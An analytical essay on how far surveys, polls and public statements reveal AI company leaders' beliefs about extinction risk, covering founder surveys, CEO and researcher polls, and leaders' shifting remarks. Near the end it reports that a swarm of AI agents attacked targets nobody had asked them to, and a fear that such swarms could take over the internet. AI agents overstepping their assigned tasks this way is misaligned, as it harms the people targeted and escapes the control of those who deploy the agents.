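The researchers say they cannot rule out that professionals run the Twitter accounts. They repeated the analysis with tweets from Giving Pledge members outside technology, who can afford publicists just as easily, and still found systematic differences. This shows that technology billionaires present themselves differently from other billionaires. The researchers also presume that a publicist expresses the client's views, but that is the point in question, because a publicist's job is to express the views the client wants to be known for, which the client may not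 hold.

### A survey that founders answered

A group led by David Broockman, a political scientist not to be confused with Hilke Brockmann, had more success asking founders for their views. One member, Greg Ferenstein, was a journalist who had covered the industry for the technology site TechCrunch. He had already surveyed 129 founders and 595 members of the public for an e-book, which he discussed at a Brookings event (2016). In City Journal's *The Disrupters*, he credited his TechCrunch connections for his access to founders, since the site then owned a large database of them.

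Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018), in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, also used a professional database, Crunchbase. They drew a random sample of 8,499 people listed there in 2013 as founders or chief executives. They tested questions on some of them, published their predictions, and in February 2017 emailed the full survey to 4,245 people they had not yet contacted. They received 691 replies, a response rate of 16%. After excluding 88 people who were neither US citizens nor residents, they had 603 to analyse.

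The 16% response rate compares well with the roughly 9% that the polling organisation Pew was getting from the general public by telephone. Earlier research on the wealthy had much more limited data. The online appendix to *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* describes one project that interviewed 83 rich people around Chicago, and another that counted any family with an income above $146,000 as wealthy because ordinary polls include so few people richer than that.

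The founders were successful but mostly not famous. A typical respondent was a millionaire running a company of about 100 people. About 2% of the respondents' companies had shut down, compared with nearly 10% in the whole sample, probably because email addresses at closed companies had stopped working. The researchers adjusted for this and other known differences and got almost the same results, but they could not adjust for unmeasured differences, such as a dislike of surveys.

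The researchers asked 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public, about 70 of whom said they were millionaires, the same questions. One question offered four combinations of views on whether the government should regulate business tightly and whether it should tax the wealthy to pay for social programmes.

| View | Technology founders | Democratic donors | Republican donors | Millionaires among the public |
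|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax the wealthy, don't regulate tightly | 60.1% | 34.7% | 20.9% | 30.3% |
| Tax the wealthy, regulate tightly | 17.9% | 62.6% | 2.8% | 31.8% |
| Neither | 19.3% | 1.5% | 74.7% | 28.8% |
| Regulate tightly, don't tax the wealthy | 2.8% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 9.1% |

Founders were the only group in the table in which a majority chose the combination in the first row. Three quarters of founders had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, and 83% favoured higher taxes on incomes above $1 million. But 82% thought it was too hard to fire workers, which put them close to Republican donors. Fewer than a quarter agreed with a description of libertarian philosophy, despite the industry's reputation.

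Founders were also more likely than any other group to say that trade policy should put the well-being of people overseas ahead of American jobs, with 44% agreeing. This suggests some concern for strangers in other countries, but the survey had no similar question about future generations.

### Principle or self-interest?

A founder who opposes regulation might just be protecting the business. Broockman and colleagues tested this by varying the business they asked about. They asked half of each group whether it was fair for the taxi app Uber to raise fares when demand was high, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on a holiday.

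Of the founders, 93% thought Uber's practice was fair and 96% thought the florists' was. Among the public, only 43% of Democrats and 51% of Republicans thought Uber's practice was fair, and majorities of both thought the florists' was unfair. Founders don't gain when florists charge more, so they seem to have been applying a general principle about prices.

A second experiment is harder to interpret. The researchers asked people how strongly they agreed, on a four-point scale, that government regulation of a particular industry does more harm than good, and varied the industry named in the question. Founders objected to regulating technology 0.78 points more than to regulating banks. Democratic donors, who had no particular stake in technology, showed the same gap, which suggests that founders weren't giving their own industry special treatment. But the gap among ordinary Democrats was only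 0.39, and compared with them the founders look a little partial to their own industry.

The team also surveyed Stanford students in 2018, on the theory that people choose an industry partly because of values they already have. Of the computer science students, 57% wanted to tax the wealthy without regulating tightly, about the same share as among the founders, compared with 39% of biology students. So part of the founders' outlook seems to predate their wealth. But only about a quarter of the computer science students wanted private-sector unions to lose influence, compared with 76% of the founders. The founders' view of unions may come from managing people or from having interests to protect.

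Broockman and colleagues admit that students could already be thinking of their future interests, though that wouldn't explain why the students want to tax the rich. In an interview in Gelfand's *The Rise of the 'Liberaltarian'* (2020), Broockman said he was sure self-interest accounted for at least some of the founders' views, and argued that principle mattered too.

The florist question is good evidence that founders weren't lying, but weaker evidence about why they hold the principle. Someone who makes a fortune in a lightly regulated market has good reason to start favoring markets in general, including the one for flowers, and would then answer the survey honestly.

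Researchers could use the same design for AI. They could ask half of a group of AI executives whether a company may build an AI system that might kill everyone, on the grounds that its rivals will build it anyway, and ask the other half the same question about laboratories that make dangerous viruses. If the executives approved of this for AI but not for viruses, they would have to explain the difference.

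### Radical optimism and existential risk

Neither study reports a question about existential risk, or about how much present people should give up for the sake of the distant future. Broockman and colleagues' closest question to AI was about regulating self-driving cars. In one of their trial surveys, they let people choose up to three issues of extreme personal importance from a list of 21. The list included the environment and climate change, but not AI or human extinction. The environment and climate change were chosen by 38% of founders, compared with 15% of the public. This is perhaps the closest measure in either study of concern for future generations, but it comes from 53 founders, and people can worry about the climate for their own sake.

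In Brookings' *A deeper look at Silicon Valley's long-term politics*, Ferenstein wrote that founders' opinions fit together because of a core belief, "a radical optimism in the future". In his account, they want growth because it pays for everything else, and they dislike unions and borders because these slow down change. In the survey, 80% said they would put economic growth ahead of policies that ensured equality but held growth back. Ferenstein accepted that founders might just be opportunists who are liberal when they have nothing to lose by it, but he thought this unlikely because the dozens of founders he and his co-authors had interviewed could explain how their views fitted together. An articulate opportunist could probably do that too, and the survey's published scales don't measure optimism.

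His strongest evidence came from Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, who told him that there could be a bad 20 years but that people who work towards progress will have a better future than present. This view allows for wars and depressions, but not for an existential catastrophe. Hoffman was talking about progress in general, so the remark is weak evidence of his p(doom), but it shows how someone can think hard about the long term without considering extinction. This is consistent with the cheerful tone that Brockmann and colleagues found in billionaires' tweets about the future.

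If Ferenstein is right about the industry, AI leaders who warn of extinction are not repeating what everybody around them says. But they may not be typical founders. In 2017 OpenAI was a small non-profit and Anthropic and xAI did not exist, so we can't confidently infer Dario Amodei's views from those of the average founder that year.

The survey is more useful as a warning against inferring founders' beliefs about AI's danger from their views on AI laws. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of founders who think the danger is imaginary would oppose a safety law, and that 60% of those who fear extinction would also oppose it because they distrust regulators. A founder's opposition would then be only slight evidence of disbelief, with a likelihood ratio of 80 to 60, or about 1.3. Support would be better evidence of fear, with a ratio of 40 to 20, or 2, unless the law would hurt the founder's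 competitors. The more founders dislike regulation in general, the less their opposition to any one law shows about whether they think AI is dangerous.

How much they dislike it now is uncertain. In *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians*, Malhotra (2023) suspected that technology leaders had moved to the right since the survey over Covid restrictions, racial equity and free speech, but said he had no survey evidence for this.

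A survey of the few dozen founders of frontier AI companies would get about half a dozen responses at the 2017 response rate, and probably none if the founders responded at the same rate as the 100 billionaires.

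## Polls on extinction risk and who answered them

People often cite a poll from the Yale CEO Summit as evidence that business leaders fear AI. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a management professor at Yale, held the summit online in June 2023. Of the 119 chief executives who answered, 34% said AI could destroy humanity in ten years and 8% said five, as Egan reported in *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity*. The other 58% said this could never happen and that they were "not worried".

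### What the Yale poll measured

The 42% in the headline is the sum of the 34% and the 8%. "Could" covers almost any probability, so executives who put the chance at one in a thousand and at 60% might both have chosen "ten years". An executive who expected disaster in 30 years had no suitable answer.

Journalists also paraphrased the question differently. Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, wrote that 42% believed AI had the potential to destroy humanity. Chief Executive's *At Yale CEO Event Honoring Steven Spielberg, Little Consensus On AI Future* reported that 42% "expected it might", which sounds much more worried.

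Sonnenfeld also asked whether people were overstating the potential catastrophe, and 42% said yes and 58% said no. If all 119 executives answered both questions, at least 16% must have said both that AI could never destroy humanity and that the catastrophe was not overstated (58 + 58 − 100 = 16). They may have had a smaller catastrophe in mind, such as mass unemployment, or answered in a hurry. Chief Executive seems to have reversed this question, reporting that 42% said AI could have catastrophic implications and 58% said it couldn't.

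The respondents ran companies such as Walmart, Coca-Cola, Xerox and Zoom, along with drug, media and manufacturing businesses. *Speculative headlines about artificial intelligence are missing the point* (Sonnenfeld and Tian, 2023) puts the attendance at 200 chief executives and describes how they were using AI. Panera was trying it at drive-through windows, and the timber company Weyerhaeuser saw uses for it in forestry. Most were customers of the AI industry, with no special knowledge of how dangerous its future products might be.

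The blog post *Yale CEO Summit June 2023* (2023) reports that Sam Altman also attended the summit, but not whether he answered the poll. If he did, his answer changed the result by less than one percentage point.

Even as a poll of ordinary chief executives, it was small. For a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the share who gave an answer and *n* is the number of people. With *p* = 0.42 and *n* = 119, this is about nine percentage points, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 33% to 51%. And this wasn't a random sample. The executives had accepted an invitation to a conference about AI, and they answered two weeks after the extinction statement had made headlines around the world.

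The poll does show that some business leaders think both that AI could destroy humanity and that its promise is real. Of the same executives, 87% said that people were not overstating the opportunity from AI, so at least 29% held both views.

A later poll of chief executives is even less informative about extinction. Axios' *Even the CEOs are worried about AI now* (2026) reports that 60% of 142 chief executives named AI or new technology as a top concern in February 2026, up from 53% the previous quarter. An executive worried only about competitors using AI better could have given that answer, and the executives' overall confidence rose in the same survey.

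### Surveys of people closer to the leaders

AI researchers and safety specialists know far more about the technology than retailers do, and some of them work for AI companies. Four recent surveys of these groups produced very different results.

AI Impacts, a research organisation, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. It emailed everyone it could find who had published in 2023 in one of six leading AI conferences or journals, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

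Field also emailed mainly conference authors for his 2025 survey, but he added about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts and people from a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety. The University College London team asked researchers in more than 90 countries one open question, and Karanam sorted most of the answers into topics by hand. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small conference for leading figures in existential risk work, polled the people who were coming.

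| Survey | Replies | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 2,052 from 19,874 invitations (10%), of which 1,580 were usable | Probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Field, 2025 | 111 from about 1,090 emails (10%) | Should technical AI researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 77% agreed |
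| University College London, published 2025 | 3,718 classified answers | "What worries you most about AI?" | 3.4% named existential risk |
| Summit on Existential Security, February 2026 | 59 people who let the organisers publish their answers | Probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |

The results in the table differ mostly because the polls asked different people different questions. Someone could use the table to argue either that experts are terrified or that hardly any of them care.

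### Who was invited and who replied

The Summit's high median is unsurprising, because people who think extinction is very unlikely don't usually make a career of preventing it. Even in this small group, estimates ranged from 5% to 95%. The lowest estimate matched the median answer in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

The Harvard event is a more direct comparison because its question was nearly the same. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the median answer before the event fell in the 40–60% range. The Harvard researchers attribute the gap largely to the kind of person who chooses to attend such an event. They also mention the more than two years that had passed, the preset answer ranges, and their added instruction about unimpeded development.

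A survey can overstate concern about extinction if worried researchers are more likely to reply. Suppose 1,000 researchers are invited, and 200 of them are worried about extinction. If 20% of the worried and 8% of the unworried reply, the survey will get replies from 40 worried researchers and 64 unworried ones. The response rate is about 10%, as it was for AI Impacts and Field, but worried researchers make up 38% of the replies and only 20% of those invited.

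The bias could also be in the opposite direction, and people refuse for many reasons. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions in AI Impacts' 2023 survey and declined because he disliked them. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that she doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that junior people, who get fewer emails, were more likely to reply.

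In the 2024 survey, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. Nine in ten of those invited did not respond, so without any information about their views, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 5% to 95%. Neither extreme is plausible, but a bigger survey with the same response rate would leave the same uncertainty.

Portfolio notes that the AI Impacts survey probably also under-represents researchers at frontier AI companies, because those companies have been publishing less at the conferences from which AI Impacts took its names. These are the researchers who work most closely with the leaders.

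### What the questions meant

"Extinction or disempowerment" combines two outcomes that people may rate very differently. One person at the Summit put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if the preferences humans hold after reflection still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they exist today were gone. Two such people could both answer 25% and still disagree about which futures to fear.

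The term "catastrophe" is even looser. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median answer was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters (people with outstanding records of prediction), according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. A group at MIT defined catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Its 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause such harm by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Humanity would survive most of these events, so none of these percentages is a p(doom).

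Small changes in a question's wording can produce very different forecasts. AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2042. When it asked about automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2098. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the dates ought to be close, and AI Impacts is not sure why they are 56 years apart. If researchers can be this inconsistent about dates, their probabilities of extinction are probably rough too.

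AI Impacts' median rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but this may overstate how much opinion changed. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their minds. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%.

The University College London question asked for a written concern about AI, not a probability. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%), all of which are already happening. A researcher who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction but is certain to spread lies might write "misinformation". That researcher would count as fairly worried in the AI Impacts survey but as unconcerned about extinction in the University College London one.

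The 3.4% also depends on how Karanam sorted the answers. She had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%), and some respondents in those categories may have meant a permanent loss of control. Adding these to the 3.4% gives at most about 10%. This supports her claim that extinction is not most researchers' main worry, but it doesn't support her broader conclusion that they are not concerned about it.

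Field used agreement scales, which have their own ambiguity. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since an engineer can think newspapers exaggerate the danger of bridges collapsing and still think bridge designers should worry about it.

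Field thinks much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Of his respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. People who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. People may also read about safety because they are already worried. Field gave his respondents short passages to read, three of them warnings about advanced technology, and their opinions hardly changed. One passage is a weak test, but the result doesn't support his explanation.

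### Dietterich's objection

Dietterich complained that AI Impacts wrote many of its questions "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some questions told respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms people at every task, an assumption not all researchers accept. He also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks carefully, and said he would rather see money go to research that assesses each risk and benefit.

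Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the AI Impacts survey because it invited speculation about extinction without specifying how AI might cause it. Some researchers pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has become increasingly concerned with extinction from AI.

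Katja Grace, who leads the survey, told Scientific American that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. She answered the charge of bias by pointing out that she had written a long piece on the arguments against the claim that AI will drive humanity extinct. She later published AI Impacts' *FAQ*, where she conceded that a terse write-up of the 2022 survey might have contributed to misunderstandings about its methods.

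The complaint about assumptions doesn't apply to the best-known result, the 2023 median of 5%. Researchers answered a question about "future AI advances", with no instruction to assume that anyone would build a machine better than people at everything. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance of such a machine, and a 10% chance that it would then destroy humanity, could have answered 5%.

Dietterich's point about prompting is harder to dismiss. People bring up extinction much less when they aren't prompted, as the London answers show. If respondents are guessing, a median of 10% doesn't mean the danger is about 10%. Grace's defence is that she is measuring opinion, and a guess is fine for that purpose, as long as readers remember it is a guess.

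### What a survey of founders would need

These polls can't replace the founders' own answers, because founders are not a random sample of researchers. Some may have started companies because they feared AI and wanted careful people to build it, and others because they thought the danger was imaginary, so we can't tell whether founders are more or less worried than the average researcher. Researchers also disagree so widely that even a perfectly accurate average would be a poor guide to any one founder's view.

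If half of the researchers who reply to these surveys put the risk of extinction at 10% or more, a chief executive who says 10% is not making an unusual claim, and the number alone is no reason to suspect hype.

Private answers may differ from public ones. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, said that executives soften their language for the press but that he hears the same people "express fear privately", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He named nobody and was explaining why he had quit in protest. An anonymous survey could test his claim.

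Such a survey would need a fixed list of people, and nearly all of them would have to reply. If 30 of 40 founders answered and 18 of them gave extinction a probability of at least 10%, the share of all 40 who hold that view would be between 45% and 70%, depending on what the other ten believe. If only six answered and four of them gave at least 10%, the range would be 10% to 95%.

The founders would also have to trust the anonymity. An independent body could collect the answers and publish only totals, with no breakdown by company. A method called randomised response would protect them further. Each founder secretly tosses a coin, says "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails, so a leaked "yes" would prove very little. If 30 of the 40 said "yes", about 20 of those answers would be due to heads. The other 10 would come from the roughly 20 founders who answered truthfully,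 which makes 50%. With so few people, the coin tosses alone would add a margin of error of about 22 percentage points either way.

The MIT group's method might also suit a poll of founders. The experts in its study rated each risk anonymously over three rounds, saw one another's reasoning and could revise their answers. But a founder's reasoning might be easy to recognise, so someone would have to paraphrase it before the others read it.

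A survey of founders should start with an open question about their worries, before it mentions extinction. It should then ask for separate probabilities of extinction and disempowerment, each with a date, and ask what founders are assuming about regulation. It would also help to ask what they want governments to do, to see whether they agree with AI researchers. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

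The most useful question would be how much the founder's own company raises or lowers the risk. Ben, the imaginary founder who joins the race to make it safer, would be willing to say publicly that his company lowers it. Clara, who thinks hers raises it, could admit this only if she were sure her answer would stay anonymous.

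## What AI company leaders have said about extinction

No survey covers the founders, so most of the evidence about their views comes from interviews, essays and testimony. Two records collect much of it. In December 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely published a compilation of what technology executives had said about AI and extinction. The Future of Life Institute keeps a newer record as part of its twice-yearly ratings of AI companies.

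### How the two records work

Lovely listed quotations with their dates and context, and didn't score anyone. He concentrated on the largest technology companies because he thought other reporters had neglected their leaders' views. He also asked for quotations he had missed, and a reader sent one of the most revealing entries, a November 2024 interview with Dario Amodei. The compilation grew out of *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, an essay in his newsletter, Obsolete, so he had an argument in mind when he chose the quotations.

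The Future of Life Institute's latest *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, assesses nine companies using 37 indicators. One indicator is how often, how specifically and how prominently a company's leaders talk about catastrophe. The institute's staff collect blog posts, testimony, interviews and signed statements as evidence, but not technical papers. Outside experts read the evidence, and each gives a company one grade for "Information Sharing", a category that includes this indicator and nine others, such as whether the company publishes its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives a model). This indicator therefore gets no grade of its own. Each expert decides how to weigh the ten indicators, and the institute averages the experts' grades.

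The result is weak evidence of how frightened a leader is. Musk has called AI an existential threat since 2014, yet his company xAI got a D, the same grade as Alibaba Cloud, whose leaders rarely mention the subject. Anthropic got a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, and Meta a D+. Even a separate grade for the indicator would measure openness, so a leader who warned of extinction purely to sell a product could score well.

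The quotations are more useful than the grades, but they need checking. The Future of Life Institute dates a remark by Demis Hassabis to 2024, though the Guardian article it links to appeared in October 2023. The institute also attributes a roughly 25% probability of catastrophe to Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, but Axios reports that Amodei gave it that figure in 2025. The essay is an unlikely source, since Amodei (2026) cautioned that nothing in it "is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood".

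The scorer, the Future of Life Institute, is not neutral either. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk. David Krueger, one of the seven experts on the panel, initiated the 2023 extinction statement. He told the institute that chief executives are "still not telling people how urgent the risk is".

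A company's entry can also change without any leader changing their mind. In its winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute wrote that Meta's leaders rarely addressed extreme risks. The summer 2026 edition describes a growing emphasis on them. Between the two editions, Yann LeCun left Meta, and the institute replaced his remarks with those of Alexandr Wang, Meta's new head of AI, including some he made before he joined.

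### Altman and Amodei

In February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI's formal founding, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was a more likely disaster, but unlikely to kill everyone. That June he said AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. The Future of Life Institute quotes him as saying that AI will "sort of" lead to the end of the world. Lovely omits "sort of", which makes the remark sound less like a joke.

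Lovely then traces how Altman's tone changed. In January 2023 an interviewer asked Altman about the worst case, and he answered "Lights out for all of us". In May, senators asked him a similar question while he was under oath, and he didn't mention extinction, although he signed the extinction statement the same month. By November he was saying "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct". In an essay published in September 2024, he named only one risk, changes to employment.

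The two remarks from 2023 are consistent, because a person can believe that the worst case is extinction and also that it won't happen. His June 2015 remark is harder to reconcile with the one from November 2023, unless he was joking in 2015 or had since changed his mind.

In 2025 Altman wrote that living through the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable". At a summit in India in 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, he said we would probably need superintelligence to work out how to govern it. By September he sounded less comfortable, saying "We are just sailing in unknown waters" in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

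In October 2023, Amodei put the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%. He included failures of the AI itself, misuse by people or states, conflict between them, and society's failure to cope, so this is not an estimate of the probability of extinction.

A year later, Amodei was avoiding the subject. When asked for his p(doom) in the November 2024 interview that Lovely's reader found, he replied that he had never liked the term. He wanted ways to measure risk that barely disturbed economic progress, and said "the last thing we wanna do is slow down".

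In January 2026 Amodei wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023. He also attacked "doomerism", meaning quasi-religious thinking about AI risk, and asked for only limited regulation until there was stronger evidence. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger thezvi took his message to be that AI might kill everyone but people should be careful not to say so too plainly.

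In September, Amodei (2026) reversed his position on the speed of AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing, "We must slow the pace." One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, in what became known as the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and that worse could follow.

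Amodei said a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. This argument is reasonable, but in November 2024 he objected to slowing down on economic grounds instead.

By contrast, the columnist Parmy Olson (2026) criticized the new essay as too weak a warning in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, noting his admission that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models.

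### Musk, Hassabis, Zuckerberg and Huang

Elon Musk has changed his message least. In September 2023 he told senators that the chance of AI killing everyone was "above zero". In October 2024 he put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10% to 20%. In February 2025 he spoke of a 20% chance of human "annihilation" (Pillay, 2025, *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders*). In spring 2026 he told the jury in his lawsuit against OpenAI that AI "could kill us all", though the lawsuit gave him an extra reason to call AI dangerous.

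Hassabis said in October 2023 that the world must take AI's risks as seriously as climate change. In 2025 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it was unclear how controllable superintelligence would be. By contrast, Sundar Pichai, who runs Google DeepMind's parent company, said in Paris in February 2025 that "the biggest risk could be missing out." But Lovely quotes a little-noticed part of a 2023 television interview in which Pichai said the downside of AI was that humanity loses control of it. The presenter explained this in a voice-over as control over disinformation and fake images, so it is uncertain what Pichai meant.

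In 2016 an interviewer asked Mark Zuckerberg whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and he said "more hysterical". He compared it to worrying about plane crashes before anyone had built a plane. In April 2024 he made a narrower claim, that nothing the field would be working on in the next year came close to posing an existential risk, which leaves open what might happen later. He has also said he loses sleep over a hostile government or untrustworthy company having a very powerful AI. He proposes distributing the technology widely so that nobody controls it alone, a position he repeated in January 2025.

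Jensen Huang told the New Yorker in November 2023 that he had never worried about AI. "All it's doing is processing data," he said. But according to the same profile, he told an audience that no AI should be able to learn without a human in the loop. In Obsolete, Lovely wondered whether Huang meant that AI couldn't learn this way or that it shouldn't be allowed to. The Future of Life Institute doesn't rate Nvidia, and neither record has anything later from Huang.

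| Leader | Early statement | Later statement | Probability given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | February 2015: superhuman AI is probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence | September 2026: agrees on the need to "pace the frontier" | None found |
| Amodei | October 2023: a civilisation-scale catastrophe is a real possibility | September 2026: companies must slow down | 10–25% (2023) and 25% (2025) for things going very badly |
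| Musk | 2014: AI is the "biggest existential threat" | September 2026: "Dario is right" | 10–20% that AI "goes bad" (2024); 20% for annihilation (2025) |
| Hassabis | October 2023: AI's risks are as serious as climate change | September 2026: Amodei's proposal is the right path | None found |
| Zuckerberg | 2016: fear of AI takeover is "more hysterical" | January 2025: AI is safest when widely distributed | None found |
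| Huang | November 2023: has never worried about AI | None found | None found |

Musk's 20% was for annihilation, while Amodei's 25% covered a much broader set of disasters. Amodei could easily be the less worried of the two about extinction, even though his figure is higher.

### The public debate of September 2026

Most people had never heard of these numbers until Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios. Evan Hubinger publicly supported him, which made matters worse for the company, and other researchers then did the same.

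One of them was Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and had just joined its board. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Axios also quotes him as saying that people would permanently lose control of superintelligence if they built it without better alignment, and that most people could then die. This claim is conditional, so it doesn't show how likely he thinks the outcome is.

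Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, according to Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*. But he called Anthropic the most responsible company in the field and said that Coxon was criticising the speed of the whole industry. Altman agreed with Amodei's September essay and said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks. Musk added three words of support. Hassabis called the proposal the right path, according to The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*.

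The leaders agreed about speed but not about p(doom). Estimates quoted in the debate went as high as 99.99%, from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, while LeCun thought doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, has estimated 10% to 20% but said that anybody who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess". It adds that inside an AI laboratory 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. If so, the difference between one leader's 10% and another's 20% may mean very little.

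### The case that fear is a business strategy

Nicolas Kayser-Bril gives a strong version of the hype hypothesis in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026). He is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that follows automated decision-making in Europe.

He starts in December 1953, when the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Other industries copied them. He argues that AI executives have found a new method, drawing attention away from the harm their products do now and towards a catastrophe those products might cause later. Politicians worried about such a catastrophe have less time to deal with discrimination and deepfakes. The executives can also claim that only they know how to control what they have made.

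Kayser-Bril's best evidence is the timing. A 2016 US government document and a 2021 European Commission document discussed the risks of AI but did not list the collapse of society among them. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, which none of them observed. That September, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the May extinction statement and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. A few months after that, Kayser-Bril writes, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

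This shows that warnings of extinction were convenient for the companies, but not that the leaders invented them for that purpose. Kayser-Bril has no document or witness to support that claim. He suggests that the executives either agreed on the plan in a secret meeting or, more probably, noticed that the story worked and went along with it. A sincere warning would have had the same effect if politicians found it easier to understand than statistical bias. The failure to observe the moratorium isn't decisive either, since Ben, the imaginary founder who joins the race to make it safer, might sign a call for everyone to stop but refuse to stop alone.

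Kayser-Bril also says that the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe. He means this to show how unusual the AI industry's strategy is, but it could equally count against his argument. If frightening people were good for business, other makers of dangerous things should have discovered this long ago. He could reply that AI is different because a machine able to destroy the world must also be able to do a great deal of paid work.

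Altman's behaviour fits the hypothesis better than the timing of the AI Act does. In May 2023 he asked Congress to regulate AI, and in the same year he lobbied against parts of the European rules and briefly threatened to leave the EU. Lovely cites a blog post, since removed at OpenAI's request, in which the software company Humanloop reported that Altman wanted regulation for future models but thought it would be a big mistake to regulate existing ones. This position would let a cynic get credit for responsibility while postponing the burden of regulation, but it would also make sense for someone who sincerely believed that today's models were harmless and future ones might be lethal.

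In 2023 Altman urged senators to license AI developers, but in 2025 he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership, according to the Future of Life Institute. His support for strict rules should have grown in that time, since the future models he spoke of have been arriving. The change makes his earlier request look less sincere. But it also counts against the theory that he wanted regulation to shut out competitors, since a licence would still have done that in 2025.

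Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, accuses some large AI companies of exaggerating existential risk to win rules that would lock out smaller competitors. Mistral is one of those smaller competitors, so Mensch has a commercial interest in dismissing the risk.

### Why the largest companies mostly dismiss extinction

Lovely argued in Obsolete that if talk of extinction helped technology companies, the leaders of the biggest ones should promote it the most loudly. When he wrote, nine of the ten most valuable companies in the world were technology firms, and Nvidia's market value had risen from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in two years. He found that Musk was the only current leader of such a company to have said explicitly that AI poses an existential risk.

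The others mostly said the opposite. Satya Nadella told an interviewer in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, or arriving fast. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. When a television presenter asked Tim Cook of Apple about extinction, he talked about regulation and never answered the question.

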